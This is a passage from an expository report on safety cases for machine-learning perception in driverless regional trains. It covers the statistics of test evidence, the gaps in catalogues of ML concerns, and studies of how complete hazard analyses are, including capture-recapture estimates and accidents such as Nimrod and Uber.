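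The railway software standard EN 50716 reflects a similar doubt. According to Röhrig, it recommends against machine learning for any function above basic integrity, the lowest safety level. Developers who use it anyway must justify their choice for the particular application and prove that their measures are effective enough for the required safety level. No standard set of measures exists yet for them to cite.

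Sometimes testers find a dangerous fault that developers cannot remove, often because changing the network would have unwanted side effects. The project added a section for such cases to the technical part of its safety case and called it "section 2½", since it did not fit the structure that the railway standard prescribes. In these cases, a team could not record the concern as absent and could only argue that something else on the train keeps the risk low.

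The German standards body DIN gives a more favourable account. In its final report, *Safe.trAIn*, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) write that the project created the prerequisites for deploying driverless regional trains. The two inspection companies could largely agree if "prerequisites" means a shared vocabulary, a test environment and a method. But they are better placed than DIN to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, because they examined the example safety case.

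However, the project never aimed at a complete safety proof, so it was not a full trial of the method. Meller and colleagues report that test data arrived late, which was one reason for extending the project by three months. Röhrig adds that this delayed the start of the assessment. The partners could not settle the four open concerns in 39 months, but this does not show that those concerns are impossible to settle. For the other concerns, the partners mostly had methods rather than measured proof.

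### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a team looks for wrong labels and finds none. This is good evidence only if the team would probably have found them had they been there. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the concern is present, and *d* the share of cases in which the test detects a concern that is present. If the test never raises a false alarm, then

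probability that the concern is present after a pass = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If 300 of 1,000 similar projects have the concern, a test that detects 80% of cases catches 240 of them. The other 60 pass, along with the 700 projects that do not have the concern, so about 8% of the 760 that pass have it. If the test detects only 30% of cases, 210 of the 910 projects that pass have the concern, or about 23%. Passing the first test is strong evidence that the concern is absent, while passing the second barely lowers its probability from the original 30%.

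If a test could have found a problem and doesn't, that is some evidence that the problem is absent. The evidence is stronger if the test was likely to find the problem had it existed. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only of a test that had no chance of finding the problem.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. An auditor who thinks there is a 60% chance that the labels are bad will lower that estimate to 23% after the team passes the better test. The developers, starting at 10%, will lower theirs to about 2%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, so they can only settle their disagreement by discussing their starting estimates or running a stronger test.

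A test's chance of detecting a problem can depend on details that the requirement leaves out. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training images contain a wrongly labelled railway switch, and an inspector reviews a random 5% of the images. The sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. But if the labelling guidelines caused the mistake and the inspector follows them too, the inspector will approve the wrong labels. The chance of detection is then zero, even though the team has met its requirement to review 5% of the images.

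Chance can also hide a problem. In the earlier example about synthetic data, the team allowed a gap of at most 0.02 between the track detector's scores on real and artificial images. Suppose the true gap is 0.03 and the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.15. The result then depends on the number of images:

| Images of each kind | Detector with a true gap of 0.03 passes | Detector with a true gap of 0.01 fails |
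|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 7% |

If the team starts with a 30% probability that the gap is 0.03 rather than 0.01, a pass on the small test lowers that probability to 18%, and a pass on the large test lowers it to 3%.

Schnitzer and colleagues ask for enough images to make the results statistically significant. That is sensible, but ordinary significance tests are designed to detect a difference, and a team with few images will often find no significant difference simply because it has too little data. A stricter rule, which such a team could not pass, is to add a margin for chance to the measured gap and require the total to stay below the limit. With 100 images of each kind, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.035, so even a detector with no measured gap would fail. With 1,000, the margin is about 0.011, and a detector passes if its measured gap is at most 0.009.

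Engineers can plant faults to estimate what share of them a test detects. If they hide 50 wrong labels in a dataset and the checking software finds 40, it detects about 80% of errors of that kind. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to find, since engineers tend to plant errors they have already thought of. Planting faults would still address part of the assessors' complaint, because it measures whether a check works rather than whether somebody carried it out.

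For corner cases, engineers have no good basis for estimating *d*. They can plant a known kind of rare scene and check whether their search finds it, but they cannot tell how many unknown kinds exist. So when a search finds nothing, they cannot say how strong the evidence of absence is.

### How many encounters a test needs

For some concerns, engineers do not need to show that a weakness is wholly absent, only that it causes failures rarely enough. The train project's target, which came from the comparison with human drivers, was a failure in at most 1% of encounters. Suppose the system gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, engineers need

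0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. Stricter limits need many more encounters:

| Highest failure rate allowed | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the system misses one person, engineers need 473 encounters in total to support the same claim about 1%, and if it misses two, they need 628. A system that finds 990 of 1,000 people has a measured failure rate of 1%, but its true rate could be as high as about 1.7% at the same confidence. Engineers can show that the true rate is at most 1% only if the system misses no more than four of the 1,000.

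A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 encounters without a failure only about 22% of the time. With a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass about 74% of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system is bad, but a team can't repeat the test until the system happens to pass, because the 95% confidence level applies to a single test planned in advance.

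The encounters must be independent. In the earlier braking example, the camera takes about 400 images while the train is stopping, but they all show the same person, clothes, background and light. If the detector misses the person in one image, it is more likely to miss them in the next, so the 400 images are much closer to one encounter than to 400. The train project had this problem because the recordings from its test site contained only two people. Weiß and colleagues judged that too little variety for testing a person detector and used a public collection of railway scenes instead.

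The encounters must also resemble those in service. Testers learn little about people at night on a rural line from recording 299 people in daylight on a test track. Röhrig considers it problematic to apply the project's measured error rates to real operation, both for this reason and because the tests were small.

Waiting for real encounters would take too long, so engineers have to stage or simulate them. If a train meets a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, 299 encounters would take about three million hours, or about six years for a fleet of 100 trains each running 5,000 hours a year. A computer can simulate 299 encounters quickly, but a perfect result shows only that the system rarely fails in the simulation. To apply that result to a real railway, engineers must show that the simulation is realistic enough, so they still have to resolve the open concern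 about synthetic data.

### Averages that hide a weak class

The earlier example of people lying on the track showed that a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. Even a large and representative test may not reveal it. Suppose 2% of the people a train meets are crouching beside the rails and the detector misses 30% of them. It misses only about 0.41% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is then

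0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The system meets its target, although the detector is about 70 times as likely to miss a crouching person as anyone else. A sample of 299 encounters would include about six crouching people. If the detector missed only crouching people, it would complete the test without a miss about 17% of the time.

To show that the failure rate for crouching people is at most 1%, engineers would need 299 successful encounters with crouching people. Collecting that many at random would take almost 15,000 encounters in total, so staging encounters with each important group is far more efficient. Ten groups would then require 2,990 successful encounters. The engineers might accept a limit of 5% for a rare group, which requires only 59, but this exposes people in that group to a higher risk. They would need to explain in the safety case why the higher risk is acceptable, because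 statistics alone can't justify it.

Deciding which groups to test is harder. Weiß and colleagues developed a method that automatically searches for groups of people the detector handles poorly. Software cuts each person out of the test images. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and texts, then assigns attributes such as age, sex and clothing by comparing each cutout with short descriptions. A second program looks for combinations of attributes for which the detector does markedly worse than average. For the project's person detector, the method listed the five weakest groups.

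This search improves on a single average score, but it can only use the attributes that CLIP labels correctly. CLIP did well on artificial images and much worse on real ones. It labelled age and sex fairly well but did worse on less obvious features, including posture. The search may therefore miss a weakness affecting crouching people if CLIP does not label them as crouching. The test images must also contain enough people of each kind, because no search can find a weakness in a group that is missing from the data.

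The number of groups also grows quickly. With ten attributes that can each take three values, there are 20,685 groups defined by one to four attributes. Most of them would contain very few of the 4,995 people in the project's test images. If engineers called a group weak whenever its result had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 1,000 groups could look weak even if the detector had no weak groups. So they have to check each suspected group on new images. If they find no weak groups, they still need to know which groups were large enough for the search to detect a problem.

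### Combining confidence across concerns

The fourth premise covers all the concerns at once. After setting concept drift aside, the train project had 21. Suppose a team settles each of them with 95% confidence, meaning a 5% chance that it has wrongly cleared the concern. If the chances are independent, the probability that it is right about all 21 is

0.95²¹ ≈ 34%

The errors are probably not independent. If the same recordings support several conclusions, a fault in the recordings could make all of them wrong together. In the most favourable case, all the errors coincide and the team is right about everything 95% of the time. In the least favourable case, the errors overlap as little as possible. Their chances add up to 21 × 5% = 105%, so the team has no guarantee of ever being right about everything. In either case, the expected number of wrongly cleared concerns is about one.

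To guarantee 95% confidence for the whole list, the team would need about 99.8% confidence on each concern. A statistical test of a 1% failure rate would then require about 600 encounters without a miss instead of 299, which may be feasible. But ruling out many of the train's concerns depends on reviews and documents. Doubling the number of reviewers does not raise confidence as predictably, especially if they share training and assumptions.

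The train could still be safe if a concern was wrongly cleared, because that concern may have little effect or another sensor may make up for it, so 34% is not the probability that the train is safe. The figure also depends on how finely the list is divided. With 95% confidence in each entry, the original nine Bosch concerns would give 63%, the revised fourteen 49% and the train's 21 about 34%. Splitting one concern into four lowers the result even though the network has not changed.

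A test of the whole system avoids this multiplication. If the train brakes correctly in 299 independent and representative encounters, the result covers missed detections from all causes together, including bad labels and poor design choices. Engineers can then use the individual concerns to find out why a system fails or to choose which encounters to stage, without combining 21 separate levels of confidence. But the result applies only to the kinds of encounter tested, and the weak groups and the doubts about simulation remain.

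Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined twelve. Five use Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which treat doubt due to missing evidence separately from evidence against a claim. One takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

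In one case, they applied a Dempster–Shafer technique to an argument about 21 hazards. With good evidence on every hazard, the support for the claim that all of them were under control was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they made the evidence on one hazard almost worthless, the support fell only to 0.77. The argument was still acceptable by the technique's own standard, because strong evidence on the other hazards masked the weak evidence on that one. When they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the support dropped to 0.08.

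In the published example of one Bayesian technique, with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the technique calculated 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86%, which is implausible. Someone relying on that result could conclude that a system was probably safe while believing that its hazard list was almost certainly incomplete.

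Another technique uses answers to questions about the people who wrote a hazard log to calculate how much to trust it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers known to be incompetent. The engineers worked independently, attended the required workshops and had their competence documented, although the documents showed that they had none. All the questions could still get the best possible answers, and the technique would report very high confidence in the log. Process evidence for AI concerns has the same weakness if a requirement can be met just by having independent experts approve a design, without checking whether they were able to judge it.

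Supporters of these techniques had published little evidence that they work. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated an assessment. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging but point out that the experimenters had used the same students' answers to set up the technique. A survey about another technique measured experts' opinions of it rather than its actual accuracy. Of the 21 safety experts surveyed, 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral.

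Graydon and Holloway answer three objections that a supporter of the techniques might raise. The first is that the implausible results are rare exceptions and the techniques are accurate enough in typical cases. They accept that this could be true but say that only studies of typical assessments could show it. The second is that assessors need some way to judge confidence and have nothing better. They reply that a number of unknown quality can be riskier than a judgement in words, because readers tend to trust its apparent precision. The third is that calculation is more systematic than judgement. They reply that a systematic method can still be wrong. They do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are mistaken.

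They also suggest three tests of whether such a technique works. Results should be similar when different assessors apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different reasonable arguments for the same system. Systems with low calculated confidence should later have more accidents than those with high confidence. This last test would be the most convincing and the hardest to carry out, since accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

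## What catalogues of concerns leave out

Even if a team settled all 21 of the train's remaining concerns, the concern-led argument would still need its completeness premise, the claim that the catalogue leaves out nothing that matters. A team can miss a weakness in four ways. The weakness may be missing from the list, or the team may strike it off as irrelevant. It may belong to a listed concern but not be covered by any of the requirements the team breaks that concern into. Or it may arise only when two tolerable weaknesses occur together.

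### Why the lists grew

Bosch listed nine concerns in 2020 and fourteen in 2024. Siemens listed 24 in 2023, and the train project kept 21 of those and added one. Most of the growth has causes other than engineers discovering new weaknesses.

Three of Bosch's five extra entries come from splitting the broad concern about unrepresentative data into four. Willers and colleagues had already described much of what these three cover, such as bias in collecting data and differences in how cameras are mounted. The other two entries widen the list's scope. Abrecht and colleagues added the side effects of design choices made during training because, they explain, the 2020 list treated training as a black box. They also added the gap between what developers intend, what they specify and what they get, though they concede that much of this could be left to systems engineering.

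The Siemens list is a compilation. Schnitzer and colleagues cite at least one earlier source for each of the 24 entries, and for eight of them they cite the Bosch paper of 2020. They call the list preliminary and say that it mainly covers neural networks, because they put it together for their power-grid trial. The same topic can be a passing remark in one list and a separate entry in another:

| Topic | Bosch, 2020 | Siemens, 2023 | Bosch, 2024 |
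|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images | A warning in the advice on testing | Separate entry | Part of "domain mismatch" |
| A changing world | One entry | Two entries, data drift and concept drift | One entry |
| Design choices in training | No entry | Separate entry | Separate entry |
| Computing too slowly | No entry | Part of an entry on hardware | A remark under performance evaluation |

The growth therefore mostly reflects regrouping and wider scope. The main headings seem to be settling, which is mildly good news for the catalogue. But the lists are not independent. Two of the engineers who wrote Bosch's first list also worked on the second, and Siemens drew on the first, so the same concerns could be missing from all three.

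A settled set of headings can also hide specific problems. Electric scooters fit under "distributional shift over time", a heading that Bosch already had in 2020, but nobody could have learned from that heading to collect pictures of scooters. Broader headings make a list easier to call complete but less useful.

Zeller and Schnitzer criticise another method for assessing AI on railways because it is unclear whether the resulting safety case is complete. The same objection applies to their own method, since they do not present lists of concerns as complete and advise teams to extend them. Extending a list is sensible, and engineers improve conventional safety checklists in the same way, but someone has to find the weakness first, possibly after trains have run with it for years. A new entry would then reopen the safety case of every train already in service.

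### How much published lists differ

A much larger comparison suggests that two lists of AI risks may have little in common. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected published classifications of AI risks and sorted their contents into 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version held about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 from 74 documents. On average, a document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20.

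Low coverage can be deliberate. The document that covers only one subdomain is about risks from several AI systems interacting, so other risks are outside its scope. Still, a team that started from a single published list without comparing it with others could easily miss a whole class of risk.

These figures do not measure how much a safety engineer's catalogue leaves out. Most of the subdomains concern harm to society, such as disinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. Nearly everything that worries the train's engineers, from wrong labels to fog, would fall under one subdomain, "lack of capability or robustness". An entry that appears to be the Siemens list covers six of the 24 subdomains, but that count is not evidence of whether the list omits a reason a train might fail to brake.

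Slattery and colleagues also excluded classifications for a single sector, which would rule out Bosch's lists for cars. They built their subdomains from the documents they had collected, so omitting a risk that nobody has written down does not lower anyone's coverage. Their repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another.

### Concerns the train project set aside

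A general list contains entries that do not matter for a given system, and the team has to decide which ones to drop using more than the list itself.

For adversarial attacks, Schnitzer and colleagues relied on the risk analysis of the whole system, where the likelihood of an attack had been judged negligible. That judgement depends on who might want to harm the train and what they could do, which are questions for a hazard analysis. The concern-led argument therefore depends on a hazard-led one here, and any mistake in the risk analysis carries over into the catalogue.

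The single judgement also covers two different threats. An attacker could alter the pixels inside the train's computer or put a misleading pattern where the camera will see it. Willers and colleagues consider altered pixels probably a negligible threat for vehicles, because the attacker would need access to the vehicle's data. A misleading pattern needs only a sticker on an object or on the lens. They want each project to choose and justify its assumptions about attackers. In the power-grid trial, the team dismissed attacks because getting false data into the system would take extreme effort. That reason suits voltage measurements but is much weaker for a camera that films open country.

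Doubts about the benefit of testing for such attacks do not justify the exclusion either. Willers and colleagues report that attackers quickly broke many published defences, but weak defences make an attack more likely to succeed. They are therefore a reason to protect the train in some other way, for example with a second type of sensor, rather than to consider the concern irrelevant.

The train's list also omits data poisoning. Zeller and Schnitzer describe the list as "slightly modified" from the earlier one and give no reason for the omission, although the 2023 framework requires a documented reason for every exclusion. Together, the two decisions remove deliberate attacks from the AI part of the safety case. A separate security assessment could deal with such attacks, but the safety case would then have to rely on it explicitly.

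The project set concept drift aside because humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime, but a camera also records clothes, luggage and vehicles, which can change in that time. Abrecht and colleagues list fashion and new technology, such as the unforeseen electric scooter, among the causes of change. If a detector mistakes a scooter rider for a pedestrian, the error may do little harm on a train, which has to brake for either. It matters more in a car because a scooter moves faster than a person on foot.

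Most such changes affect only the inputs, so they count as data drift, which the project could not show to be under control. Setting concept drift aside is therefore safe only if someone solves data drift. The argument about human evolution also does not cover changes in the railway's own rules. If the operator lowers the weight at which a fallen branch counts as a dangerous obstacle, the train must brake for some branches it could previously ignore. This is concept drift because the correct response to the same picture has changed, even though branches have not.

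Defenders of the method reply that experts review each exclusion, which gives an auditor something definite to challenge. But the team that approves the exclusion of adversarial attacks needs expertise in safety, AI and the field of use, but not in security, even though it must judge what attackers might do. The requirement also doesn't set a date or an event, such as a published attack on a similar camera, after which the team must reconsider.

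### What a team can lose in breaking a concern down

Schnitzer and colleagues concede that a team can lose information when it breaks a concern down, but they deliberately give no detailed rules for doing so because the right ones depend on the system. Two teams can therefore start from the same concern and end up with different requirements. A reviewer can compare the list of concerns with other published lists, but usually has nothing similar to compare with the goals derived from those concerns.

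For example, the robustness goals for the train's track detector cover attacks, six kinds of disturbance and a search for unknown conditions, but none requires the detected track to stay steady from one image to the next. Abrecht and colleagues count unsteadiness over time as a form of brittleness, since a network may find an object in one video frame and lose it in the next even though the scene has hardly changed.

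Suppose that, with droplets on the lens, the detector scores 0.92 on nine images out of ten and 0.12 on the tenth. Its average score is 0.84, above the minimum of 0.82 in the earlier example. If the camera takes ten images a second, the detector loses most of the track about once a second. Other software on the train may compensate for these failures, but the team could meet the robustness requirements without checking that it does.

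The evidence for a requirement can also come from something other than the system that will carry passengers. The test for the effect of wrong labels, for example, compares two specially trained copies of the detector. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to the detector on the train only if that detector has the same training setup, including the network's architecture and starting values. If the developers later switch to a larger network, the safety case may still record the requirement as met even though the evidence no longer applies.

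### Concerns that are tolerable only one at a time

The robustness requirement sets a minimum score for each condition separately, but a train can run at night with droplets on the lens. In the earlier example, the detector scored 0.86 in poor lighting and 0.84 with dust or droplets, and passed both tests. If it scores 0.90 in good conditions, poor lighting lowers the score by 0.04 and droplets lower it by 0.06. If these losses add up, the score with both is 0.80, which is below either minimum. The true loss could be greater, because droplets scatter light from lamps and make dark parts of the picture harder to see.

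The six conditions form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Engineers can skip combinations that do not occur and focus on common ones, but they still have to produce realistic images of each combination they test. The project had not resolved its concern about artificial images even for single conditions.

Two entries in the catalogue can interact more dangerously when one weakness disables the protection against another. Suppose the detector becomes less accurate as the surroundings slowly change. This might be tolerable if it reported low confidence in unfamiliar scenes, so that the train could slow down. Suppose also that its confidence is slightly too high on familiar images, which might be tolerable too. Abrecht and colleagues note that confidence values become less reliable on data unlike the training data, and Willers and colleagues cite a proof that common types of network can be arbitrarily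 confident about inputs far from the training data. The detector may therefore report high confidence in the unfamiliar scenes where it is less accurate, and the train would not slow down.

The same thing can happen during development when the test images have the same gap as the training images, or when the network learns an error from wrong labels and the error goes undetected because the test labels are wrong in the same way.

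Concerns may also share a remedy. Abrecht and colleagues note that combining sensors can help with adversarial attacks, with objects that flicker in and out of view, and with estimating uncertainty. A team could use lidar to address several concerns in its table, but if the lidar failed, all of them would return at once. The *Landscape* method organises its table by single concerns, although the 21 concerns form 210 pairs, so an auditor who checks it row by row could miss such connections.

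The Siemens method does deal with interactions between remedies. Under the 2023 framework, the team weighs a remedy's side effects before applying it and measures again afterwards. The new measurements show whether each concern is still within its own limit, but not what happens when several weaknesses, all within their limits, affect the train on the same night.

Defenders can also point to the required search for unknown conditions, which Schnitzer and colleagues call counterfactual analysis. This search could in principle reveal the combination of darkness and droplets. The stated goal is that the search "has shown no unknown weaknesses", but the requirement derived from it is only a minimum score on the cases that the engineers have found. This requirement is easier to meet after a careless search that finds a few easy cases than after a thorough one that finds many hard cases.

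The team could correct this by setting requirements for the search itself. It could set a minimum search time, much as Fraunhofer's ScrutinAI score accounts for how long an expert has looked for weaknesses. It could also require a certain amount of randomly recorded track. Willers and colleagues favour random recordings because they believe engineers can find unpredictable problems only by chance, but they add that no practical amount of recording would cover everything a vehicle might meet.

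## What hazard analyses leave out

The hazard-led argument also assumes that the hazard log is complete, which nobody can check directly because no full list of hazards exists. Since at least 1988, researchers have instead compared the results of hazard analyses with accidents, with other teams' results and with the results of other methods. The evidence is still thin, because most of the studies are small and none measured what an analysis had missed in a system built around a neural network.

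### Comparing an analysis with accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They judged that engineers would have identified 55% of the contributing factors if they had applied four common methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, to the whole plant. The share was 66% for physical factors, 49% for human ones, and 33% for factors in management and information.

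These figures are judgements made in hindsight, since nobody ran the analyses before the accidents. Someone who knows how an accident happened may overestimate a method's chance of revealing the cause, which would make the figures too high. But a plant's accidents tend to come from hazards that its engineers had not already found and controlled, which would make the figures too low. The study does not show which effect is larger.

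Its list of the hardest factors to find is still useful for the train. Besides maintenance and design errors, it includes misdiagnosis of the state of the process, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the plant is doing. A perception system makes the same kind of error when it places a person beside the track who is actually standing on the track.

Suokas also ran experiments in which several teams searched for hazards using several methods. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that, in his results, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that anyone in the experiment had found, but only 71% of the hazards in accident reports. Part of the gap may arise because the first figure counts only hazards within HAZOP's scope. The rest could come from hazards that everyone in the experiment missed, which cannot lower the first figure.

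Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared hazard analyses with investigations of real incidents. They studied a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One team spent two hours answering "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent about six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72. The FMEA team gave 12 of its risks the highest rating, and none of these had a full match on the other team's list.

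Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors. Both teams largely missed this problem. They had worked from the same diagram, which covered only tasks the service itself controlled. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left this off the final list because it did not fit the step-by-step procedure. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples.

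The same thing could happen to the train if the engineers' diagram covered only the on-board computers. They could examine every signal in it thoroughly and still not consider the construction crew that moved the track or the control-centre worker who is tired of false alarms.

### Comparing methods on the same system

Supporters of STPA say it finds hazards that older methods miss. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a collision warning system for aircraft. The students had two hours of training and two hours of work per method. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group derived.

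| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but its figures add up to 100%, so they show how the reported requirements were divided among the methods, not what share of all the requirements each method found. The column could look the same even if all the groups had missed half of the requirements.

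STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The result for each method comes from just three group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis. This is modest evidence that beginners find more with STPA, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analysed a system that warns a car's driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. FMEA gave 21 hazards and STPA gave 22. The researchers counted 13 hazards on both lists and 30 different hazards in all. Many of these "hazards" are missing or wrong signals inside the car, which are causes in the terms used so far.

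Each method found hazards that the other missed. When the researchers matched the two lists, only the STPA list included unnecessary braking, one of the dangers in the train's brake command. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as late messages. But FMEA found eight hazards that were not on the STPA list. Neither method found any human errors, possibly because the system involves little human input. The researchers describe their comparison as qualitative and conclude that the two methods gave similar results.

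More favourable evidence for STPA comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where some 60 staff took part in seminars and workshops on the method. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, writes that they found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This result carries more weight than a classroom exercise because working engineers examined real designs. But Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and he does not say how many flaws they found. No second team re-examined the designs with a traditional method, so a fresh look using any method might have found the same flaws. The exercise also could not show which flaws STPA had missed.

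The Commission's staff were also asked to consider a company that bases its safety case largely on the completeness premise, the claim that STPA has found all the significant hazards. They reported that the Commission had no sufficiently specific criteria for judging the results of a hazard analysis or the competence of the people who performed it. An inspector assessing a driverless train would face the same difficulty.

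*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017), a review of methods for the process industry, calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. It states that HAZOP and FMEA "do not guarantee completeness" and that only a system approach can provide it. STPA is such an approach, but it missed eight hazards in the car, which is a reason to doubt that it is complete. The comparisons support using two methods more than relying on either one.

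### Estimating what nobody found

With two independent analyses, we can estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch more and check what share of those are marked.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the hazards too, then its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

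estimated total = hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2 ÷ hazards found by both

= 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four remain unseen. Even when the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is subject to chance, and with numbers this small the true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45.

The calculation assumes that one team is no more likely to find a hazard if the other team found it. This is false when the teams think alike. For example, the system might really have 60 hazards, including 20 that involve deliberate attacks, which both teams miss because nobody on either team knows about security. If the teams search the other 40 independently, and one finds 75% of them and the other 60%, they report 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common, as before. The estimated total is still 40, which implies that 4 hazards are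 unseen, but the actual number is 24.

The estimate is also too low when some hazards are harder to find than others, even if the teams work separately and have no shared blind spot. Suppose each team finds 80% of 30 easy hazards and 20% of 30 hard ones. Each team then finds 30 hazards on average, and about 20 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 44 hazards instead of 60. The estimate is best treated as a rough minimum unless the teams had very different methods and backgrounds.

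Caseley and colleagues applied the method to real hazard logs. The British Ministry of Defence had asked two contractors to develop competing designs for equipment on a land vehicle, and both had to analyse the equipment's safety. An independent auditor compared their logs halfway through this phase, and a second auditor compared them at the end without seeing the earlier results. The table shows these comparisons alongside those from the clinic and the car. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match. The estimate for the car comes from applying the formula to the published counts.

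| Analyses compared | Hazards or risks on each list | On both lists | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| Contractors, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |
| Clinic | 61 and 72 | about 23 | about 110 | 190 |
| Car, FMEA and STPA | 21 and 22 | 13 | 30 | 35.5 |

Halfway through, the contractors had each found an estimated 49% to 67% of the hazards, and by the end they had each found 85% to 88%. Some of the early differences arose because the designs were different. Others were omissions, as one contractor had not listed excessive vibration and the other had not listed inadequate ventilation. The ministry later told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions, so the comparison was useful regardless of how accurate the estimate was.

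The final estimate of less than one unseen hazard is harder to believe. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements under the same safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. The clinic's estimate is probably too low as well, because both teams used the diagram that left out other services.

The estimate also depends on how analysts decide that two entries describe the same hazard. One contractor listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other wrote only "human error". In the car study, two of the STPA hazards each corresponded to two from FMEA. If an analyst counts each of those FMEA pairs as one hazard, FMEA has 19 hazards and the two lists share 11. Although neither analysis has changed, the estimated total then rises from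 35.5 to 38, and the estimated number of unseen hazards rises from 5.5 to 8.

The estimate can also be too high when the methods direct people to different parts of a system, because their lists then overlap less than independent lists would. This could be true of FMEA and STPA. For the train, if two teams with different backgrounds produced lists that barely overlapped, that would be a useful warning. A large overlap would be weaker reassurance, particularly if the same project office had briefed both teams.

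### Nimrod, Uber and Cruise

Even when engineers list a hazard in the hazard log, they may misjudge it or never finish dealing with it. Investigators have found such failures after serious accidents.

The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan had a safety case built around a hazard log. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had handed over its work with many hazards still marked "open" or "unclassified". In a passage that Hawkins quotes, he calls the safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". He also complained that it missed the key dangers, although the log did list the fatal one, a fire in the part of the aircraft where a very hot air duct ran close to fuel. The engineers had wrongly rated such a fire as improbable.

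Caseley and colleagues found that competent engineers can judge the same hazard very differently. The two defence contractors had 35 hazards in common at the end of their work. They gave 23 of them the same severity, differed by one grade on seven, and differed by two grades on three. On the other two, one contractor expected a negligible outcome and the other a catastrophic one. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs. Even so, the number of hazards in a log is poor evidence of whether the engineers have assessed them correctly.

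In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, the car was roughly 110 metres away at that point and could easily have stopped. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

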